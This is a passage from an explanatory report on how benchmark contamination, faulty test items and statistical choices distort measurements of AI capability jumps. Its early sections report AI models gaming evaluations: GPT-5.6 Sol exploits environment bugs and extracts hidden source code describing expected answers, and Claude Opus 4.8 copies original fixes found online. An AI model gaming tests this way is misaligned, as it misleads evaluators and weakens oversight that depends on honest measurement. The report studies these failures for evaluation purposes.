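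Cursor stands to gain from the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, although it also published a 20.7-point gap for its own model, the largest in the study. Cursor's test environments predated a change by the SWE-bench developers that removes the later history, so other testers may see smaller gaps. GPT models generally had smaller gaps. The strict harness may also block legitimate uses of the web, in which case part of the drop in scores reflects lost skill rather than less cheating.

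### Earning marks without doing the task

A model can also exploit the scoring, for instance by working out what a hidden test checks and producing only that. If this works on long tasks as well as short ones, scores stop falling as tasks get harder, and any measure based on the difficulty at which scores fall becomes unreliable.

This happened when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

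| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% time horizon is then below, exactly or above 20 hours, respectively. If the success rate is still above 50% on the longest tasks, the horizon is longer than any task tested and the estimate is an extrapolation. METR considers 270 hours far outside the range where its tasks give reliable measurements.

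Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than a year of progress at the pace in METR's January table, a doubling every 89 days. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. There was no jump by METR's usual rule, but there was a very large one if cheating counts as success. Whether a capability trigger based on time horizons fired would have depended on how it counted cheating, which many people writing triggers would not think to specify.

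METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may well be right, but a capability trigger can't rely on the trend, because its purpose is to detect when a model departs from that trend. An analyst who uses the trend to decide which measurement to believe will never find a departure. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

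How often a model cheats depends partly on its instructions. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects the rate, and Cursor saw more attempts to cheat when it told the model to keep working without stopping. A tester who rewrites the prompt between two models could create a spurious jump this way.

### What the detection methods miss

The most direct defence against training on the test is to use items written after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench does this by continually adding new programming problems. However, a model with web access may find the answers to new items, and later models may have trained on them. The 2025 AIME was a new test for models whose training data stopped in 2024, but Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on public web data up to May 2025, which may include the problems. A lower score on new items also does not prove that a model trained on the old ones,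 because the new items may be harder.

Private test items stay unseen for longer, but a tester who reaches a model through its developer's servers has to send the items there. Keeping items private also doesn't prevent practice on similar public puzzles, as with ARC-AGI-1, or cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found ways to learn about a test suite that was supposed to be hidden.

Another approach is to reword the items and see whether the score falls. In the MATH experiment, when Schaeffer and colleagues changed the wording or the numbers, the contaminated models' scores dropped to nearly zero, the level of the clean models. But Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found a kind of leak that rewording doesn't remove. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with an identifying key and four options, and made the correct option impossible to work out from the task. Two copies of each model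 then learned the answers to different halves of the tasks.

On tasks whose answers they had not seen, the models scored about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. Seeing the answers raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names and structure around the problem changed too. The models had learned which answer went with which key, and these changes left the keys the same. A score that falls on reworded items is therefore good evidence of memorised text, but a model whose score holds up may still have seen the answers. The size of the effect is specific to these artificial tasks, because a model can partly work out the answers to real items.

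Transcripts are most useful for detecting answers that the model looked up, because a search leaves a record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their automatic detector with human judgments on one benchmark. It caught 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. A memorised answer may leave no trace unless the model's working is visibly wrong, as in the AIME example.

Statistical detectors look for signs of memorization in the probabilities a model gives to an item's text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases. LLM Dataset Inference did best in the first set of tests, where it was right in 28 of 32 cases. It checks whether the benchmark shows more signs of memorization than a comparison set that was definitely not in the model's training data. It can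 raise a false alarm when the comparison items differ in style from the benchmark, and suitable unseen items are hard to find. CoDeC, another of the three, was right in only 16 of those 32 cases because it reported contamination every time.

A developer can also remove the evidence of contamination, even by accident. In the experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues, the best detector initially had an 89% chance of ranking a question the model had trained on above one it hadn't. A short round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers, made most detectors less accurate. The contaminated model still scored 5 points more than a clean one given the same two stages of training. When the researchers instead trained a finished reasoning model on benchmark questions and worked solutions, most detectors did little better than guessing.

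*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. It recommends reporting "no contamination detected" together with the method and the auditor's access, and not treating that result as evidence that the training data were clean.

### Why repetition doesn't help, and how screening can go too far

Averaging over runs does not remove the error caused by a leaked answer, because the answer is available on every run. For example, the AIME score that Anthropic doubts was an average over five trials.

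Suppose two models of equal ability would each solve the same 250 items on a 500-item test, but the new one has memorised the answers to 50 items, including 25 of those 250. It scores 55% on every run, so repeating the test doesn't reduce the 5-point error. Comparing the models item by item makes the false gain look more convincing. The results differ on 25 items, all 25 favour the new model, and chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 17 million tries. The difference in scores is real, but this comparison can't distinguish memorised answers from greater ability.

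Counting every suspect answer as a failure is also risky, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to solve the item itself. If Cursor had counted every retrieved fix as a failure, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro. It scored 73.0% in the strict harness, so it could apparently have written most of the fixes it looked up. METR's usual rule has the same weakness, and its figure of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is too low if the model could have done some of the tasks without cheating.

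The remedy is to close the leak and rerun the affected items. In the changelog to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 answers on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those items, the model still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it nearly four times as much.

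Uneven screening for leaked answers can also hide a jump. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic searched Opus 4.5's transcripts for signs that it had found answers online, reviewed the suspect ones by hand and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Anthropic notes that its methods had improved significantly since it tested earlier Claude models, which may affect their scores. If leaked answers still inflate the old scores but not the new one, the measured gain is too small and a trigger may miss a real jump. A tester who tightens the screening also has to apply it to the old models.

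## Tests that are too easy, too hard or broken

A test can still have bad items after every leak is closed. If the items are far too hard or far too easy for current models, the score barely changes, whatever the models learn. Some items are also faulty, so correct work gets marked wrong or incomplete work gets marked right.

### From ability to score

Researchers who analyse exams describe each item with a curve that links a person's ability to the chance of solving it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this version for an index of mathematical skill:

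chance of solving the item = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation for whole benchmarks instead of single items.

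Suppose that the ability of nine successive models rises from −4 to +4 in steps of one unit, and that a is 1. The table gives their expected scores on two benchmarks. On the first, every item has difficulty 0. On the second, the items are split equally among difficulties −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4.

| Ability | Score, equal difficulties | Score, spread difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 13% |
| −3 | 5% | 21% |
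| −2 | 12% | 30% |
| −1 | 27% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% |

On the first benchmark, progress seems to start slowly, surge and then stall, although every model improved by the same amount. Scores on the second rise by 8 to 10 points from each model to the next. Spreading out the items' difficulties removes most of the false surge but leaves fewer items near any one model's level, so detecting a single step in the middle of the range takes a larger test.

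### Leaving the floor, reaching the ceiling

A straight line fitted to the first three scores on the equal-difficulty benchmark (2%, 5% and 12%) would predict 16% for the next model and 21% for the one after, but they would score 27% and 50%. A trigger based on that line would give a false alarm no later than the second of these models.

The opposite error, missing a real jump, occurs near the top of the scale. Suppose the model after the one at ability 3 improves by three units instead of the usual one. The score rises from 95% to 99.8%, whereas a one-unit step would have raised it to 98%. On a 100-item test, the difference between the two steps is about two correct answers.

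Random variation makes this worse. A tester needs about 66 items of this kind to detect a one-unit step from 27% to 50% with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, but about 570 to detect a one-unit step from 95% to 98%. A saturated benchmark can therefore hide a jump until a harder test replaces it, and by then several models may have been released.

The same gain in ability can raise a benchmark score by very different amounts, depending on the starting score. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the tasks were all sound and equally hard, that would be a gain of 2.6 units of ability on a log-odds scale. An equal gain before those eight months would have raised the score by 21 points, from about 2% to 23%, and an equal gain afterwards would raise it by 18 points, from 80% to 98%. Progress may still have been fast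 over the eight months, but the 57-point rise alone isn't enough to tell.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro

However, OpenAI estimated in an audit published in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks are faulty, a figure that lies between the results of two reviews. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the hidden tests that grade them, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. In one review, AI agents that could run the code and inspect the project investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers assessed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

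Three of the four kinds of fault make a task unfairly hard. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, some instructions leave out a requirement, and some point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

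The first review's count leaves 531 of the 731 tasks sound, and the engineers' count leaves 482. A model that failed every broken task could therefore score at most 73% by the first count or 66% by the second. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones by the first count and at least 105 by the second.

Many of these passes come from the fourth kind of fault, where the tests check too little of the requested feature and an incomplete fix passes. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks, and the engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4%, about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 26 to 36 passes on tasks that should have been unfairly hard. A model may sometimes guess the unstated requirement, perhaps because it is a common convention. It may also have found the project's original fix, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in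 Cursor's study. That fix has the second space, so it passes the test that an honest solution fails. Overly strict tests can therefore give a model that copies the original fix an advantage over one that solves the task.

The audit may understate the problem, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. OpenAI also had something to gain from discrediting SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had included the benchmark in an index of coding agents, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on it, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. When the firm replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark in June, Codex rose from 65 to 76 on the index without any change in the model. The firm's reason was that some models had copied solutions. This is independent evidence for distrusting the scores, but it doesn't support the 30% figure.

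### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath contains several hundred very hard mathematics problems, which Epoch AI has mostly kept private. A model submits its answer as a short program and gets one point if the answer is correct. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers checked the flags, Epoch AI put the share at 42%. The version it released on 12 June, described on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrects 135 problems and drops 12. That leaves 338, including 43 in Tier 4, the hardest group.

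Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked in a similar order on the new version of FrontierMath but all scored higher. This suggests that most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, as Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, points out. The article also reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 problems and 72.5% on the new ones.

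The faults probably don't explain all of that rise. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19, its score of 35% would mean it solved about 57% of the sound problems. The remaining 15-point gap to 72.5% could be chance, since the standard error of that score on about 40 problems is 7 points. The corrected problems may also be easier than the rest, or the two runs may have used different set-ups. Digital Applied took its figures from several secondary sources, so the size of the change is uncertain, though the direction agrees with Epoch AI's own statement.

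A chart that joined scores from before and after the Tier 4 correction would show a large spurious jump in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected test, 53 points above GPT-5.5's old score but only about 15 points above its corrected score.

The old version measured jumps poorly, even though the order of the models hardly changed. If 38% of the items are impossible, the highest possible score is 62%, and a true gap of 20 points between two models shrinks to about 12.

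### Rescaling between floor and ceiling

Rather than repair every item, an analyst can try to correct the scores. Many tests have a floor above zero because models can guess, and a ceiling below 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible to do perfectly. For an index based on WeirdML V2, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, Epoch AI rescales each raw accuracy p as follows:

rescaled accuracy = max(0, (p − g)/(m − g))

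where g is the accuracy of guessing and m is the highest achievable accuracy. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 90%, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(90 − 25), or 23%. A model that does worse than guessing gets zero. Epoch AI took the values of g and m from the benchmark and then fitted the logistic curve to the rescaled numbers.

The result depends heavily on m. Setting the rescaled accuracy equal to σ(a(θ − b)) and solving for ability gives

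θ = b + (1/a) × ln((p − g)/(m − p))

The term m − p is the remaining distance to the ceiling, and small errors in m matter more as it shrinks. If a = 1, raising the assumed ceiling by one point lowers the estimated ability of a model 40 points below the original ceiling by 0.02 units, and that of a model two points below it by 0.41.

If four successive models score 40%, 55%, 65% and 70% on a test where guessing earns nothing, the estimated gains in ability depend on the highest score assumed to be achievable.

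| Assumed ceiling | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.23 | slowing |
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.77 | roughly steady |
| 72% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.33 | speeding up |

A three-point difference in the assumed ceiling is enough to make steady progress look like an acceleration. If a later model scored 74%, the 72% ceiling would clearly be wrong, but until then no one could detect the mistake from the scores.

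The same problem appears in real data from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of its tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks, the ceiling would be about 83.6%. The record score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 0.35 units of ability if the ceiling is 100% but about 1.25 units if it is 83.6%. Progress that seemed to be slowing could therefore have been about three and a half times as large as it looked. The true ceiling is probably between 83.6% and 100%, because models had apparently memorised the fixes for some of the faulty tasks and could pass them.

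A wrong ceiling also affects models far below it. Epoch AI jointly estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty and discrimination of each question. If the assumed ceiling of one question is too high, the strongest models level off below it, and the question's estimated discrimination may be too low as a result. The question then counts for less in comparisons between any two models, including weak ones. An index built from many benchmarks dilutes such errors, unless several of its benchmarks have the same fault.

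### Too few long tasks

METR also uses the logistic curve to measure time horizon, with task length in place of difficulty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines the horizon as the length at which the curve fitted to a model's results crosses 50%. The tasks the model passes about half the time determine the result. For today's strongest models, those tasks are long, and METR has few of them.

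The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer and only five take 16 hours or longer. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the time on the 82 shortest tasks, which take up to four minutes, and that this adds almost nothing to the estimate. On the logistic curve, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. That is 0.25 for a task with even odds and 0.02 for one with a 98% pass rate, so the 82 short tasks together give about as much information as six tasks with even odds.

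Adding long tasks makes estimates of a model's time horizon much more precise. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Before that change, another forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, had warned that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon significantly.

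METR gives each model six attempts at each task, but the repeats do little to reduce the uncertainty on the longest tasks. On tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a stronger model behaved like this on the five longest tasks, its average success rate on them would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points with six attempts per task and 18 with unlimited attempts. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

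The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. If those estimates were twice the true times, the measured horizons of the strongest models could be nearly double what they should be, while those of older models, which depend on shorter tasks, would hardly change. The error would look like up to three months of extra progress at the pace in METR's January table.

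Broken tasks cause a different problem at short task lengths. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, partly because it would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of tasks were impossible at every length, including the shortest, even a perfect model would have no 99% horizon.

Adding harder tasks solves the saturation problem but changes the measurement. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This raised GPT-5's time horizon and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Since 2023 the time horizon had been doubling every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the faster trend comes from the choice of tasks.

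METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite includes tasks far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is about 40 hours, it is 2.5 times the 16 hours that the previous suite could reliably measure. A chart that put the new figure next to an old one of 16 hours would show a jump, even if the models had improved steadily and the old suite could not measure the improvement. To check whether the jump was real, METR would have to run the earlier models on the new tasks, and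 in January it could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

Some of the November tasks were too hard for the models. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. A score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to a useful design, so when a model first produces one, the earlier scores won't show whether the advance was sudden.

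## Testing whether a trend has bent

Running old models on new tasks shows how much better the new models are, but not whether progress has sped up. To test for a speedup, analysts put many models on one scale, fit a line to the frontier and look for a date when the line gets steeper. Measurement error matters more here than for a single score, because a slope is calculated from a difference between scores, and a bend from a difference between slopes.

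### Linking models that never took the same test

A capability index relies on models that took more than one benchmark. Suppose model A took only an easy benchmark, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1. A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we set to 0. B scores 88% on it, which puts B at 2. B scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above B, at 4. C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so C is at 4. A and C are now on the same scale, although their benchmarks had no questions in common.

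C's estimated capability depends on B's scores. If B had scored 5% on the hard benchmark instead of 12%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 5, and so would C's estimated capability. An error in a linking model's scores shifts the estimates for every model beyond the link in the same direction, which looks like a change of pace on a chart.

Real indices have many links, which limits the effect of an error in any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version of the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also gives each model a 90% interval, which extends about 3 points either side of the estimate for recent frontier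 models and runs from 121 to 130 for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

Whether a trend has bent also depends on the scale. A time horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 at equal intervals grows increasingly fast in hours, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. Epoch AI uses the logarithm, so an acceleration in time horizons means that the doubling time has shortened. A capability index has no equally natural unit, and the forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ in this respect.

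### A line in two pieces

The simplest test for a bend fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

index value = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. A computer tries many values of τ and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

A line with one bend fits at least as well as a single straight line, whatever the data, because it has two more quantities to adjust. A better fit alone is therefore no evidence of a bend. Some analysts set a threshold, such as a slope ratio of 2, and ignore smaller bends. Others use a criterion that penalises each extra quantity, and accept the bend only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

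Fitting two joined lines can also make a one-off rise look like faster progress. Suppose the frontier gains 6 points a year, rises by 4 points at once when a new kind of model appears, and then continues at 6 points a year. With a new model every month and the first line held fixed, a year of data after the rise gives a second slope of about 12, a slope ratio of 2. After three years the ratio is down to 1.3, because the one-off rise is spread over a longer period. A government that received the first figure might expect progress to continue at double speed when it was already back to 6 points a year.

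### What the test finds when nothing has changed

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured how often this method goes wrong. Its researchers simulated AI progress so that they could check the method against a known trend. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years, and ability rose by about 0.55 units a year at first and then faster from some date on. These units are on the paper's scale, which differs from the one with 130 and 150. The researchers simulated 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty, had each model take a random quarter of them, and kept only the scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated the index from these scores alone, fitted a two-piece line to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

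They varied the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times the old pace), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that accelerated (25% or all of them). With baseline noise and every model accelerating, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise mattered most, with detection taking 4.1 times as long on average at the highest level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

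The researchers then ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration. It falsely reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, it would report one only 2.6 times as often when one had occurred as when none had. The researchers call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend it as a monitoring tool that flags possible accelerations for further investigation.

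Part of the reason is probably that the breakpoint is chosen by searching for the date at which the data most resemble a bend. Random variation nearly always produces some resemblance. The risk of finding a false bend is greatest near the end of the series, where a few models determine the second slope.

The paper reports how long detection took in its simulations but not what share of accelerations the method missed, so we know the method's false-alarm rate better than its power. The appendix lists different settings from the main text, with accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and a share of 10% instead of 25%, and it is unclear which simulations the 38% covers. The simulated noise follows a bell curve, but errors in real scores may not.

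On real data, the method put a breakpoint in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The slope ratio of 1.95 just missed the threshold of 2. Adding sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to 1.7 and moved the breakpoint to the middle of 2024.

### A detector with lower error rates

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, reports much better figures for a different test, which looks for a "jolt", meaning that acceleration is increasing. The first derivative of capability is its speed of improvement, the second is its acceleration and the third is the jolt. The detector smooths a series of scores, estimates the derivatives and combines several signs of a jolt, including how long it lasts. Orban tested it on simulated series with three levels of noise.

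| Noise | Real jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

These rates don't show that the jolt detector is better than the two-piece fit. The "medium" noise here may not match the baseline noise in the other paper, and Orban's simulations start from a finished capability curve, so they leave out the step of estimating ability from patchy benchmark results. In every row, the detector misses as many real jolts as it falsely reports, as would happen if its settings were adjusted until the two errors balanced. Orban did search over settings, and he reports no check on separate simulations. He also says the detector has not yet been validated on real data.

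Orban calls growth superexponential when its third derivative is positive, but ordinary exponential growth also has a positive third derivative. By that criterion alone, time horizons with a constant doubling time of four months would count as a jolt.

Higher derivatives also magnify noise. Suppose four models appear at equal intervals and each index value has an independent error of 1 point. The gain from one model to the next then has an error of 1.4 points, the change in that gain has an error of 2.4, and the change in that change (the jolt) has an error of 4.5. Smoothing reduces these errors but needs many more data points than frontier models provide.

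### Two releases two months apart

The same effect makes a slope unreliable when it rests on two releases close together. Suppose the frontier rises 15 points a year and a new model comes out two months after the last. The trend predicts a gain of 2.5 points. For the slope ratio to reach 1.86, the ratio Anthropic calculated for Claude Mythos Preview, the measured gain has to be 1.86 × 2.5 = 4.65 points. If the true gain were on trend, a measurement error of 2.15 points would be enough to produce that ratio.

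A standard deviation of 2 points is reasonable for the error in a gain measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 90% interval of ±3 points on one model's score corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the errors in two scores were independent, the standard deviation for the gain would be 2.6 points, but neighbouring models are scored on many of the same benchmarks, so part of the error cancels. The excess of 2.15 points is therefore 1.08 standard deviations, and chance alone produces an excess at least that large about 14% of the time.

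| Months between releases | Gain predicted by the trend | Chance of a ratio of 1.86 or more if nothing has changed | Chance of a ratio of 1.86 or more if the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 points | 30% | 53% |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 14% | 57% |
| 4 | 5 points | 1.6% | 64% |
| 6 | 7.5 points | under 0.1% | 70% |

After one month, a ratio this high is less than twice as likely if the pace has doubled as it is if the pace has not changed. After six months, the same ratio is very strong evidence that the pace has doubled rather than stayed the same. The calculation treats the old slope as exactly known, which makes the false-alarm figures somewhat too low.

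Real releases behave much as the table suggests. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, thirteen reasoning models set successive records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. Epoch AI fits them with a single straight line that rises 14 points a year. Yet the slope from each record to the next ranges from 0.1 to 3.9 times that pace, and three of the twelve slopes are more than 1.86 times it. Those three steps ended with o3, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, which appeared 16, 23 and 28 days after the previous record, the three shortest gaps in the series.

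### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI has looked for an acceleration in its own index several times. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a breakpoint in April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90% faster. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put the slopes before and after at about 8 and 15 points a year, and found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

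In April 2026 Epoch AI used a more demanding method, judging curves by their predictions instead of their fit to past data. It applied the method to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematical skill, and an index based on WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a two-piece line that the software used only if the data justified a bend. A third consisted of two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Epoch AI allowed the remaining five to curve upwards but not downwards, so they could represent an acceleration but not a slowdown. These ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

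Epoch AI tested the curves' predictions with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early date (June 2024 for the index) and measured how far the predictions were from the scores of later models. Then it added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process to the end of the series. A curve that follows the noise will fit past data closely but predict badly. Epoch AI chose the average error over the next six months as its main measure before it compared the curves.

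Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models' line started with a one-off jump and was then two to three times as steep as the other. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for those conditions. But the series includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers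 can train heavily on such tasks. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be narrower than it appears from its headline figures.

To find the curves close to the best, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time, or a block of a tenth of the series, and checked whether the ranking changed. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test", and its false-alarm rate is unknown. The study also covers only one period with one suspected acceleration, and its four measures are not independent because they respond to the same models. The essay on the lack of a good scale argues that the index and the time horizon might both have sped up in 2024 because of a shared flaw in measurement.

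### Did reasoning models cause the bend?

The breakpoint comes too early for reasoning models to explain it fully. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in time horizons began around February or March 2024, but o1-preview, the first reasoning model, came out in September. Several models that are not reasoning models are also on the faster trend. The breakpoint in the index, April 2024, is also months before o1-preview.

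In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models rises 6.4 points a year and is fitted to ten record-setting models, starting with GPT-4. The next record came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher. Without GPT-4, the slope is 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the reasoning slope to the non-reasoning slope falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

Including or excluding GPT-4 hardly changes the one-off rise. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, their line was 4.7 points above the other line with GPT-4 included and 4.9 points above it without. On this evidence, reasoning models brought several months' worth of progress at once, but the frontier was already speeding up before them. How much they added to the slope depends mainly on whether GPT-4 is included.

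GPT-4's index value is also uncertain. Moving it from one end of its 90% interval to the other, with the other models fixed, changes the slope ratio from 1.6 to 3.0. Leaving GPT-4 out isn't obviously better, because it was the frontier for most of 2023 and, by this measure, progress nearly stopped after it. Epoch AI started with GPT-4 because it considers that model the first frontier model in its data.

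### Choices that can create a bend

Someone who picks the breakpoint after seeing the scores can usually find a date that gives a high slope ratio. Analyses of time horizons alone have placed breakpoints in February or March 2024 and in October 2024. If the breakpoint is set at the date of a particular release, the line after it begins with an inflated gain, because a release attracts attention when its score is high, and a high score is partly luck.

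The starting date works in the opposite direction, by changing the first slope. If growth happened to be slow in the early period, later growth looks like an acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised this problem with its own study of Anthropic's progress in 2026, warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

Another choice is whether to use every release or only those that set a record. Including every release mixes in small, cheap models whose developers never meant them for the frontier. Using only record-setters removes these, but small errors can then change which models count. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not set a record because it was 2 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which came out three weeks earlier. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 is 0.2 points ahead. Neither model had changed,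 but Epoch AI had more results and had revised its method.

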